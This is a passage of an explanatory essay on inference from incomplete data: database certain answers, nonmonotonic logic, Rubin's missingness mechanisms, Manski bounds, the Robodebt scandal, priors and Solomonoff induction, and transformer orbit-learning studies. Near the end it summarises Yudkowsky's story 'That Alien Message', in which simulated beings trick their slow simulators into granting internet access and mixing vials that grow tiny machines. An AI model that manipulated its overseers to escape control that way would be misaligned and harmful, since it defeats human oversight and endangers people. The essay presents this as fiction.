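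A cleverer method can often avoid trying every possibility, as with Levesque's puzzle about Jack, Anne and George, but probably not always. Suppose a table lists the regions of a map, each with a blank colour that must be red, green or blue, and we want to know whether any two neighbouring regions have the same colour. The answer is certainly yes only if there is no way to colour the map with those three colours without giving two neighbours the same one. A single colouring without a clash would prove that yes isn't certain, but finding one, or showing that none exists, is hard for large maps. Computing certain answers is, in general, coNP-hard. Every known method can take a time that grows extremely fast as the database grows, and most researchers doubt that anyone will find a better one.

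Negation causes most of the difficulty. Guagliardo and Libkin note that SQL never gives a false positive if the query contains no "not", no `<>` and no subtraction of one list from another. For these queries a computer can quickly find exactly the certain answers by treating each blank as a new value that differs from all the known ones.

For the rest, one method finds some of the certain answers and guarantees that it returns nothing else. To list the patients who are certainly not allergic to penicillin, it starts with everybody and removes anyone who could be allergic, in this case Amir and Carol, which leaves Beth. In tests, the largest group of queries took only 1 to 4 per cent longer than ordinary SQL and some queries ran faster, but the slowest group took two to four times as long. An earlier method had equally good theoretical guarantees but ran out of memory on some queries with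 fewer than 1,000 rows.

Console and colleagues also describe a probabilistic shortcut that is much easier to compute. It imagines filling each blank at random from an unlimited range of values and accepts any answer that is correct with probability 1. This would be a terrible way to decide Carol's treatment. When the range is unlimited, any particular allergy has probability zero, however common it is in reality, so Carol would "almost certainly" not be allergic to penicillin.

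### Conclusions that can be taken back

People usually draw conclusions before they are certain, so they sometimes have to withdraw them. Someone who hears a burglar alarm may conclude that there was a break-in, then learn that an earthquake set it off. In deductive logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion, a property called monotonicity. Reasoning under the closed-world assumption lacks this property. If a timetable lists no noon flight, we conclude that there isn't one, but adding a noon flight to the timetable cancels that conclusion.

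In 1980 Raymond Reiter and John McCarthy, two pioneers of artificial intelligence, each published a more general logic for conclusions that can be taken back. Reiter added default rules, which have three parts:

alarm : burglar and no earthquake / burglar

Under this default rule, we conclude that there is a burglar if the alarm has sounded and everything we know is consistent with there being a burglar and no earthquake. If the radio reports an earthquake, the consistency condition fails and we withdraw the conclusion. If the police have also seen a burglar climbing out of the window, we keep the conclusion because it no longer depends on the default.

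In McCarthy's version, circumscription, the rule is that if the alarm sounds and nothing abnormal is happening, there is a burglar. Earthquakes count as abnormal. The reasoner considers only situations with as few abnormalities as the known facts allow.

Default rules, which apply unless something known contradicts them, can conflict. Suppose one rule is that an alarm means there is a burglar, and another is that a quiet dog means there isn't. If the alarm sounds and the dog is quiet, whichever rule the reasoner applies first blocks the other. Reiter's logic therefore permits two sets of conclusions, one with a burglar and one without. Researchers spent years on schemes for choosing between such sets.

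Yudkowsky thinks they were using the wrong mathematics. He argues that taking back a conclusion goes against the nature of logic, and that a Bayesian network handles the alarm much better. A Bayesian network is a diagram of which things affect which, with probabilities attached. Suppose burglars come on one night in 1,000 and earthquakes on one night in 9,000, independently, and the alarm sounds whenever either happens and never otherwise. Burglaries are nine times as common as earthquakes, so when the alarm sounds, the probability of a burglar is about 90 per cent. If the radio then reports an earthquake, the probability of a burglar falls back to one in 1,000, because the earthquake fully accounts for the alarm. The reasoner never asserted that there was a burglar, so there is nothing to retract. If the dog is quiet, the network takes that evidence into account too and still gives a single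 probability.

Defenders of nonmonotonic logic reply that people usually don't have the probabilities, and the figures above are indeed invented. McCarthy also argued that people have to decide which possibilities to include before they can calculate anything. The network leaves out faulty wiring and lorries hitting the wall, and leaving them out is itself a default assumption. Many defaults are also conventions that have nothing to do with likelihood. A passenger who assumes that an unlisted flight doesn't exist is relying on the convention that timetables list every flight, and doesn't need to estimate a probability. Exact calculation in large networks with loops is also intractable in the worst case.

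Yudkowsky seems to be right about the burglar alarm. An insurer can count burglaries, and a householder deciding whether to go downstairs wants to know whether the probability of a burglary is 90 per cent or 0.1 per cent. The replies are stronger for timetables, laws and other rules with exceptions, where there is often nothing to count.

### Why the answers are missing

Statisticians have the same problem when people don't reply to surveys. Suppose the clinic writes to 1,000 patients to ask whether they took all their tablets last month. Of the 800 who reply, 480 (60 per cent) say yes. Whether 60 per cent is a good estimate for all 1,000 patients depends on why the other 200 didn't reply.

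In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin proposed a classification of the reasons that statisticians still use:

| Mechanism | What the chance of a blank depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | nothing in the data, recorded or not | the post office loses a sack of letters |
| Missing at random | only things that are on record | younger patients reply less often, but among patients of the same age, those who took their tablets and those who didn't are equally likely to reply |
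| Missing not at random | the missing answer itself, even after allowing for everything on record | patients who skipped their tablets are embarrassed and throw the letter away |

"Missing at random" is a confusing name, because the blanks can follow a strong pattern as long as the records account for it. In symbols, let R be the pattern of blanks, and split the data into an observed part and a missing part. The data are missing at random if

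P(R | observed, missing) = P(R | observed),

so that, once you know the observed part, the missing part makes no difference to the chance of that pattern.

The clinic can test the first mechanism against its records. Suppose it has everyone's age this time, and the replies break down as follows:

| Age | Letters sent | Replies | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 or over | 340 | 320 | 288 |
| Under 60 | 660 | 480 | 192 |

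About 94 per cent of the older patients replied, but only 73 per cent of the younger ones, so the answers are not missing completely at random. If they are missing at random given age, the clinic can correct for this. Of those who replied, 90 per cent of the older patients and 40 per cent of the younger ones said yes. Applying these rates to the 20 older and 180 younger patients who didn't reply adds an estimated 18 and 72 yes answers, which brings the total to 570 out of 1,000, or 57 per cent.

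But perhaps none of the 200 patients who didn't reply took their tablets. Then the true share is 48 per cent, and the answers are missing not at random. The clinic would have the same 800 letters either way, so no analysis of them can distinguish the two cases. In 2008 Geert Molenberghs and colleagues proved more generally that for every model in which data are missing not at random, there is one in which they are missing at random that fits the observed data equally well. To learn more, the clinic could phone some of the 200.

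### Manski's bounds

The economist Charles Manski recommends starting with what the data establish without any assumption about the people who didn't answer. Let q be the share of the silent 200 who took all their tablets. Then the share among all 1,000 patients is

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × q = 0.48 + 0.2q.

Nobody knows q, but it must be between 0 and 1, so if the people who replied told the truth, the true share is between 48 and 68 per cent. This range is certain, like the wedding headcount of 70 to 76. The clinic can be sure that more than 40 per cent of its patients took all their tablets, but not that most of them did.

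The single figure of 60 per cent is correct only if q is 0.6, which means that the silent patients were just like the others. The age-adjusted figure of 57 per cent is correct only if q is 0.45. Neither value of q is based on data from the silent patients.

Sending more letters wouldn't narrow the range. If the clinic wrote to a million people and a fifth of them didn't reply, it would still be 20 percentage points wide. Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the available kind, together with the stated assumptions, would narrow it to a single value. The share here isn't identified without strong enough assumptions about q. If the clinic assumes only that people who didn't reply were no more likely to have taken their tablets than people who replied, q is at most 0.6 and the range narrows to between 48 and 60 per cent. Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" is that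 conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. A health official may find a 20-point range annoying, but comparing it with a narrower one shows how much the assumptions narrowed it.

### Filling in the blanks several times

Many analyses need a complete table, so statisticians often fill in the blanks, a practice called imputation. Filling each blank with a single best guess makes the results look more precise than they are, because the computer treats the guesses as real data.

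Rubin's remedy was multiple imputation. The analyst fills in all the blanks at random, using a model of what the missing answers are likely to be, and repeats this to get several complete tables. Suppose the clinic makes five, and the share of patients who took their tablets comes out at 56.2, 57.9, 56.8, 57.5 and 56.6 per cent. The final estimate is the average, 57 per cent. To get its variance, Rubin's rule combines the two sources of uncertainty:

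total variance = W + (1 + 1/m) × B,

where m is the number of tables, W is the average variance that each table would give on its own, and B is the variance between their estimates. If the clinic regards its 1,000 patients as a sample from a larger population, W is about 2.45 and B is 0.475, so the total is about 3.02. The 95 per cent margin of error grows from about 3.1 points to 3.4.

The extra 0.3 points accounts for the uncertainty about the 200 missing answers, provided that the model is right. Standard multiple imputation assumes that the data are missing at random. If embarrassed patients threw the letter away, all five tables are wrong in the same direction, and the margin of error doesn't cover that error. A careful analyst would repeat the imputation with lower and lower rates for the patients who didn't reply and report how much the result changes.

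### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people after filling in their missing fortnightly incomes with an assumption that was often false. Welfare payments in Australia depend on what a recipient earns each fortnight, but the tax office had only the total that each employer had paid over a longer period, often the whole year. The Royal Commission into the scheme described how it worked in an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). A computer compared the employers' totals with what recipients had declared, and the Department of Human Services asked people to explain any difference online. If someone didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or agreed that the total was right, the system divided the total evenly among the fortnights and treated the result as that person's income.

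Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and truthfully declared no income for the other half. Her employer reported A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight, including the 13 fortnights in which she earned nothing. To keep the sums simple, assume the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. She was entitled to the full A$500 while she was out of work, so she owed nothing. But an income of A$1,000 would have entitled her to only A$50, so the system would conclude that she owed A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850. The scheme could add a 10 per cent penalty.

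The A$26,000 and the division are both correct, but many patterns of fortnightly income add up to A$26,000, and the system used the one in which every fortnight is the same. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised that averaged figures could not establish a debt without evidence that the person had a steady income over exactly the period the employer had reported. Statisticians would say that the debt was not identified without the assumption of steady income.

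The assumption might have been reasonable for salaried office workers, but many people receive benefits because their work is irregular. A federal judge, Justice Murphy, said in 2021 that this should have been "obvious" to the government, according to The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021). Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher quoted in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, said that people had long known that recipients' earnings varied through the year.

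The department could also have looked for the missing figures. Before Robodebt, its officers used the same mismatches only to choose about 20,000 files a year for review. They checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, made the employer supply more detailed pay records. Under the new scheme, the department planned 866,857 reviews for three financial years. Recipients had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months.

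Many people never answered, and the system assumed they had nothing to correct, just as a passenger assumes that no train runs when the timetable lists none. In trials in 2015, only about 40 per cent of people contacted the department. Some of the others had moved house, and some didn't understand what it wanted. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes the Commission's conclusion that these results should have been alarming, because they implied that 60 per cent of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

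The government's lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. Members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals set aside some debts because averaging alone could not prove them, but the department carried on. In November 2019 it stopped raising debts on averaged income alone, and the Federal Court declared that such figures could not establish a debt. The following year the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and to write off debts of A$1.751 billion.

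In July 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Justice Murphy, who had far less evidence, had thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. The Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and it knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the scheme raised debts against them. It made 57 recommendations, including that the agencies should document the basis for the assumptions behind any such savings measure, including where the data came from, and that the government should open the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions to independent experts.

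The Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. According to the latter's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One intentionally misled officials preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and the other intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The National Anti-Corruption Commission didn't refer either person to prosecutors because there was not enough admissible evidence.

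The Federal Court approved a first settlement of the class action, worth A$112 million, in June 2021. The claimants' lawyers appealed in 2024, after the Royal Commission had uncovered the attempts to mislead investigators. On 23 June 2026 the court approved a new settlement that added A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 registered claimants will share it. The scheme cost the government more than A$2.4 billion in total, according to SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*. The government had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion. Claimants who chose a fixed payment should get their money by March 2027, but those who asked for an individual assessment will have to wait until at least mid-2028.

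## Where do the assumptions that fill a gap come from?

The Australian government filled gaps in its records by assuming that people earn the same amount every fortnight, and statisticians often fill theirs by assuming that answers are missing at random. Neither assumption is in the data. For about three hundred years, people have been looking for a neutral assumption that anybody could use without knowing anything about the subject.

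### Hume's problem

In 1748 the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what reason anyone has to expect the sun to rise tomorrow. Deduction doesn't provide one, because there is no contradiction in supposing that the sun has risen every day so far and will not rise tomorrow. The past regularity of nature doesn't provide one either, because using it to predict tomorrow assumes that the future will be like the past, which is what Hume was asking about.

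The same circular defence works for terrible methods. A gambler who believes that luck always turns, and has lost every bet he made on this principle, can reply that the principle is now due for a success.

Hume's argument implies that observations support a conclusion about something unobserved only when combined with an assumption that didn't come from those observations. This doesn't mean that the sun will fail to rise, and Hume himself went on expecting sunrises, which he put down to habit.

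### Three heads, two predictions

Bayes' rule makes it possible to calculate how much the assumption contributes. For a hypothesis H and data D, the rule is

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D).

P(H) is the prior, and P(D | H) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true.

Suppose a stranger in a pub tosses a coin three times and gets three heads. Dina and Ewan both think that the coin is either fair or two-headed. Three heads have a probability of 1/8 with a fair coin and 1 with a two-headed one, so if p is the prior probability of a two-headed coin, the probability after three heads is

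p / (p + (1 − p)/8).

Dina used to work in a magic shop and starts with p = 1/2. Ewan starts with p = 1/1,000.

| | Two-headed, before the tosses | Two-headed, after three heads | Fourth toss is heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 50% | 89% | 94% |
| Ewan | 0.1% | 0.8% | 50.4% |

They saw the same three tosses and both applied the rule correctly, but Dina should bet heavily on heads and Ewan should hardly bother.

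More data would bring them closer to agreement. After 20 heads in a row, even Ewan would be 99.9 per cent sure that the coin was two-headed. But this happens only because the two hypotheses predict different data. Suppose Dina also considers a trick coin with a magnet in it, which lands heads for the first 100 tosses and tails after that. For those 100 tosses it behaves just like a two-headed coin, so if she starts out thinking it a million times less likely than a two-headed coin, she will still think so after 100 heads. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point about emeralds. Every emerald anyone has seen fits both the hypothesis that all emeralds are green and the hypothesis that emeralds are green if someone has already observed them and blue if not.

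Dina based her prior on data from years of selling trick coins. But to use it she has to assume that this stranger is like her customers, which is Hume's problem again. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes the usual Bayesian view that rationality requires people to have consistent probabilities and to update them by the rule, but doesn't tell them which probabilities to start with.

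### Indifference and the cube factory

The oldest attempt to do better is the principle of indifference, which is to assign equal probabilities to possibilities when you have no reason to think one more likely than another. It works well for dice and playing cards, where people largely agree on what the possibilities are.

In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen used a cube factory to show how the principle of indifference fails. The factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres, and that's all anyone knows about it. What is the probability that the next cube has a side of 1 centimetre or less?

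| Quantity | Range | The cube is small enough if the quantity is at most | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a side | 0 to 2 cm | 1 cm | 1/2 |
| Area of a face | 0 to 4 cm² | 1 cm² | 1/4 |
| Volume | 0 to 8 cm³ | 1 cm³ | 1/8 |

The three rows describe the same cubes, but indifference about length gives one answer and indifference about volume another. Someone who knows nothing about the factory has no reason to prefer any of them. (A real cube factory probably makes a few standard sizes, so all three may be wrong.)

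The coin has the same problem. There are 16 possible sequences of four tosses. If they are all equally likely, then after three heads HHHH and HHHT are equally likely, and the chance of a fourth head is 1/2. But someone could instead be indifferent about the number of heads, giving probability 1/5 to each number from 0 to 4. Then HHHH has probability 1/5. The four sequences with exactly three heads share 1/5 equally, so HHHT has probability 1/20, and the chance of a fourth head after three heads is 4/5.

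Indifference about sequences, which treats every sequence of heads and tails as equally likely, makes learning impossible, even though it looks like the more modest choice. However many heads come up, the next toss is still 50:50. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, trace this observation to George Boole in 1854, and say that philosophers and statisticians long ago gave up on indifference as an objective source of priors.

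### Jaynes and maximum entropy

The physicist Edwin Jaynes tried to rescue the principle by specifying more carefully what a person is ignorant of. Someone who doesn't know the scale of a thing might give equal probability to ranges with the same ratio, so that a side is as likely to be between 1 and 2 centimetres as between 2 and 4. If the cubes have sides of 1 to 10 centimetres, the chance that a side is at most 5 is then log 5 / log 10, or about 70 per cent. Their faces range from 1 to 100 square centimetres, and the chance that a face is at most 25 is log 25 / log 100, which is the same. This method doesn't work for van Fraassen's factory, because its cubes can be arbitrarily small and probability can't be spread evenly over an endless series of halvings.

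Jaynes's best-known proposal is the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy extends the measure of uncertainty for a coin toss, in bits, to any number of possibilities:

H = Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ).

The principle is to list what you know as constraints on the probabilities and then choose the probabilities with the highest entropy that satisfy them. Suppose you know only that a certain die has averaged 4.5 over a great many throws, where a fair die would average 3.5. Maximum entropy gives the numbers from 1 to 6 these probabilities:

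| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 11% | 17% | 24% | 35% |

Jaynes argued that making any other choice means claiming information you don't have. That seems a good reason to bet using these figures, but it isn't evidence about the die. A die that lands only on 4 and 5, equally often, also averages 4.5, but the table gives those two numbers a combined probability of only 41 per cent.

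The principle also has the same problems as indifference. You have to choose a scale for a quantity like size before you can apply the principle, so the cube factory problem arises again. With no constraints, entropy is highest when all sequences of tosses are equally likely, which means that seeing three heads doesn't change the probability of heads on the next toss.

### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every pattern a computer program can produce. Write the data as a string of 0s and 1s and treat every program whose output begins with that string as a hypothesis. A program of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The weight of a string x is the sum

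M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), over all programs p whose output begins with x,

counting each program without any useless digits on the end. The probability that the next digit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is the string x followed by a 1.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives the example of a string of ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros for ever takes two lines, and one that prints ten zeros and then ones takes about six. If the shortest versions are 20 and 50 bits long, the first has 2³⁰ (about a billion) times the weight of the second, although both fit the data perfectly. This seems to give a principled reason to expect another zero and to ignore the possibility that a coin has a magnet in it.

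Solomonoff's method also comes with a remarkable guarantee. Suppose a program of k bits produces the digits. Then M never gives the string so far a weight below 2^−k, because that program always contributes to the sum. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities that the method gave to each correct digit in turn. Their product is at least M's weight for the whole string, so

p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × … ≥ 2^−k.

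Taking logarithms shows that the sum of ln(1/pₜ) is at most k ln 2, or about 0.69k. Since 1 − p is never more than ln(1/p), the sum of the shortfalls (1 − pₜ) has the same limit. For a 1,000-bit program, the shortfalls add up to at most about 693 over an infinite sequence, so the predictions must eventually become almost perfect. A similar result holds for partly random sequences if a program can calculate the probabilities. Arguments about what a superintelligence could infer from little data often rely on this guarantee.

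The guarantee depends less on simplicity than it seems to. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), which strongly favours the method, gives the bound for any prior as ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. Any prior that gives every computable pattern some weight therefore succeeds eventually, even one that prefers complicated patterns to simple ones as far as it can. Sterkenburg concludes that it isn't clear what a preference for simplicity adds.

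No computer can run Solomonoff's method, because it would have to find out what every possible program eventually prints, and no general procedure can do that. A computable method cannot replace it either. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every prediction method a computer can run fails to learn some pattern that a computer can produce. For any such method, a fairly simple program can run the method on the digits so far and then print whichever digit the method rates as less likely. The method then never gives the correct digit more than a 50 per cent chance, however many digits it has processed.

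The method also depends on the choice of programming language or, strictly speaking, of the reference machine that runs the programs. Someone could design a machine on which a short command prints ten zeros and then ones, while printing only zeros takes a long program. With that machine, Solomonoff's method predicts a one after ten zeros.

Defenders reply that the choice of machine makes only a limited difference. Any such machine can imitate any other if it first reads a translation program, so the shortest programs for the same data on two machines differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits. As data accumulate, predictions based on different machines almost surely converge. But a translation program of 1,000 bits could change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and nobody has infinite data. Neth adds that the reply works only for the ideal method. Two approximations that a computer can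 run may disagree for ever, and more evidence can even increase the disagreement.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that everyone agree on one reference machine. This would make results easier to compare, but people can agree on a machine that suits the world badly. Solomonoff, who invented the universal prior, seems to have thought that users should instead choose a machine that reflects what they already know. According to *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015), he found an objective machine but rejected it because it contained no prior information, which he considered necessary.

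### No free lunch

In the 1990s the computer scientist David Wolpert proved that no learning method is better than any other if every possible truth is equally likely. For example, a stall sells red, yellow and green peppers, and each colour may be hot or mild. You have tasted the red and the yellow and want to guess the green. One method is to guess that it is like the yellow, and another is to guess the opposite. If every combination of hot and mild is equally likely, each method has a one in two chance of being right.

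| Red | Yellow | Green | "Same as yellow" | "Opposite of yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | hot | hot | right | wrong |
| hot | hot | mild | wrong | right |
| hot | mild | hot | wrong | right |
| hot | mild | mild | right | wrong |
| mild | hot | hot | right | wrong |
| mild | hot | mild | wrong | right |
| mild | mild | hot | wrong | right |
| mild | mild | mild | right | wrong |

The table lists all eight ways to label the three peppers "hot" or "mild", and each method is right for four of them. No method could do better, because whatever the red and yellow peppers taste like, two labelings remain possible, and the green pepper is hot in one and mild in the other.

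Wolpert's theorem generalises this. Averaged over all functions, every learning method has an error rate of exactly one half on the cases it hasn't seen, no matter how sensible the method is or how much computing power it uses. Statisticians often choose between methods by cross-validation, picking the one that did best on data they held back. Averaged over all functions, picking the one that did worst works just as well.

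The standard reply is that the world isn't a random draw from all possible functions. If it were, photographs would look like television static. Fewer than one in a million strings of digits can be compressed by more than 20 bits, yet people routinely compress pictures, text and sound. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share much of their structure, and that neural networks have an inductive bias suited to it.

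Wolpert agreed that some methods work better in the real world, but claimed that nobody can justify them without an assumption about which functions are likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that he needs to justify his own assumption, since treating all functions as equally likely amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They are right, and this defeats the claim that all methods are equally good. But they still accept a weaker claim, that any method that uses only data will do badly in some situation where another method does well. A method that always guesses "same as yellow" will fail at a stall where only the green peppers are different.

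This doesn't solve Hume's problem either, because all the evidence that the world has structure comes from the past. In practice, people choose assumptions that have worked and watch for signs that they have stopped working. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard methods require an explicit choice of assumptions. For example, an analyst who fits a straight line to data tells the program to consider only straight lines, and the program can then find the one that fits best.

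*Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), a paper about AI in physics, makes the same point about neural networks, where the choice is easier to overlook. Engineers can build a network that must treat a rotated image like the original, or they can train it on many rotated images and hope that it learns to. Building the rule in makes a stronger assumption and requires less data, but it can exclude the right answer if a detector's flaws depend on direction.

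Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that engineers use for almost everything. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) tested how well the standard design suits different tasks by replacing some of its fixed mathematical functions with adjustable curves and optimising them for one dataset at a time. In most cases this helped only slightly, so the standard design's built-in assumptions seem to suit many purposes.

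### Kepler, Newton and 20 billion tokens

In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. Later that century Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Kepler's laws are enough to predict where a planet will be. Newton's also apply to tides and cannonballs.

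Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer that had learned to predict orbits had also learned Newton's law. They simulated 10 million sequences of positions, each with 1,000 observations of a sun and its planets. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token, like a word in a text. The data came to 20 billion tokens, and they used it to train a transformer with 109 million adjustable parameters to predict the next position.

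On solar systems it hadn't seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of what you would get by assuming that the planet stays where it is.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model, meaning that they trained it a little further on a new task, which was to predict the force on each planet. For our own solar system, they supplied 1 per cent of the true forces and compared the model's predictions with the rest. Many of its arrows had the wrong length or didn't point at the sun. In a larger test on 10,000 simulated systems, they used a program that searches for formulas to find the law of gravity that best matched the model's predictions. They did this for five samples of systems and got five different laws, all nonsensical. One was

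F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),

and three of the five didn't include distance at all. As a check, they gave a very simple learning method the true masses, positions and velocities. From its predictions, the search program found Newton's law all five times.

Missing data could be part of the explanation, but not all of it. A light planet follows the same orbit whatever its mass, so its orbit doesn't reveal its mass, which the force depends on. But the model still did badly in the test on our solar system, where the researchers removed the effect of mass by scaling each planet's forces so that the largest was 1. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, and got another wrong law.

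A better explanation is that nothing in the training favoured learning forces over learning ellipses. Real planets pull on one another and stray slightly from their ellipses, which is how astronomers found Neptune in 1846. Vafa and colleagues left out these pulls and generated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation, so Kepler's laws fitted all 20 billion tokens exactly. A model that learned only ellipses would have made no mistakes for more data to correct.

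The researchers found something similar with the board game Othello. They took models that had learned to predict legal moves and fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. These models often got the board wrong, but in a way that left the same moves legal. The models had learned as much about the board as they needed to predict legal moves.

Vafa and colleagues also gave three general-purpose models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) an orbit with 10 of its 450 force values filled in, without saying that the values were forces. The models mostly filled in the other 440 badly, although their training data certainly included text about Newton. All three models are now well out of date, and the test covered only five solar systems.

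### Adding three biases

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the reason by changing the assumptions built into the transformer. They used simpler data, with one planet going round a fixed sun, 100 positions per orbit and the same strength of gravity every time. They made three changes:

- **Spatial smoothness.** To a new transformer, bins 3,000 and 3,001 are as unrelated as any other two tokens, and it has to learn from data that they are neighbours. When the researchers examined the model that Vafa and colleagues had trained, they found that it had learned this only roughly. A circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. They replaced the bins with ordinary continuous coordinates.
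- **Stability.** With continuous coordinates, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training taught the model to recover from its own errors.
- **Temporal locality.** They limited how many past positions the model could use. In Newtonian mechanics two are enough if they are close together, because they give the planet's position and velocity.

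To see what each model had learned, they used linear probes, which test whether a simple weighted sum of a model's internal values gives some quantity of interest. These are the approximate R² values:

| Past positions available | Force on the planet | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |

The model's internal values matched Kepler's ellipses almost perfectly when it had a long context, and Newton's forces when it had a short one. The long-context model also made better predictions, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the model that predicted orbits more accurately would therefore have meant choosing the one further from Newton.

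The result doesn't show that the transformer discovered Newton's law. The strength of gravity never varied, so the model didn't need to learn how force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a probe can only find quantities that researchers already thought to look for. They didn't repeat the fine-tuning test that the earlier model had failed.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) ran a test of that kind in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. They fine-tuned several orbit models on 25 force values per orbit and measured how closely the predicted forces matched the true direction, on a scale where 1 is an exact match and 0 is a right angle away. A plain transformer averaged 0.34. The best version, which used positions relative to the star and was also trained on how each body moves from one moment to the next, averaged 0.54. This is a clear improvement, but the score is still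 poor, and the results come from a single training run of each model.

More data can partly make up for a missing bias, but the amount needed can be large. In a simplified test with waves instead of orbits, Liu and colleagues found that doubling the number of bins meant the model needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn equally well which bins were neighbours. With 7,000 bins, adding data helped less and less, but cutting the number of bins to 128 greatly improved the result without more data or computing power.

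The changes that helped came from researchers who already knew the relevant physics. Liu and colleagues tried a context of two positions because they knew that two are enough for Newton's equation. Christou and colleagues improved another model's forecasts by training it to output angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. They calculated it with a textbook formula. A physicist studying a system whose law is unknown would have to guess which quantities to add.

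## How much could a very capable reasoner learn from very little data?

The orbit model that failed to find Newton's law of gravity was trained on 20 billion tokens. In his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence, a reasoner far more capable than any human, would think of a better law than Newton's after seeing three frames of a falling apple.

### The flickering stars

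The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. One night, stars start to change brightness, one every second. Each becomes exactly 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer, and people record the sequence as 0s and 1s. When the changes stop after about seven weeks, people have recorded 4,194,304 bits, about as much data as a small photograph. The bits form a grid of 512 by 256 cells, with 32 bits in each cell.

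Scientists spend the next ten years on the grid. Now and then they show bright students only the first 32 rows and test how well the students' theories predict the other 224. Two theories survive, one that the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space and one that it is a cellular automaton, like the rows of cells that Finzi and colleagues used. Then a second grid arrives, and its first 128 bits rule out the automaton. A third grid forces a major revision of the remaining theory, and later grids bring few surprises.

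The senders turn out to be slow and not very bright, and our universe is apparently a simulation on their computer. In three of their days, humanity persuades them to give it internet access, reads their physics papers and tricks one of them into mixing some vials, whose contents grow into tiny machines.

Yudkowsky argues that people, even Einstein, learn far less from their observations than they could. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time, by the third frame of a falling apple. The theory would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis" compared with Newton's, but the superintelligence would be directly considering it. It might even guess the theory from the first frame, if that frame showed a bent blade of grass. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that the superintelligence would believe general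 relativity, let alone have confirmed it.

The third frame is the first to show acceleration. If the camera takes 30 frames a second, an apple falling from rest drops 0.54 centimetres between the first frame and the second, and 1.63 centimetres between the second and the third. Dividing the difference, 1.09 centimetres, by the square of the time between frames (1/30 of a second) gives 9.8 metres per second squared, the usual figure for gravity at the Earth's surface.

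### What one bit can do

People sometimes object that there is a theoretical limit on how much anyone can deduce from a finite amount of data. Yudkowsky agrees, and says the limit is that one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability.

To see why, suppose that each of your hypotheses makes a definite prediction about the next bit, and that the ones predicting a 1 have a total probability of p. If a 1 arrives, you eliminate the others, which had a probability of 1 − p. If a 0 arrives, you eliminate p. On average you eliminate

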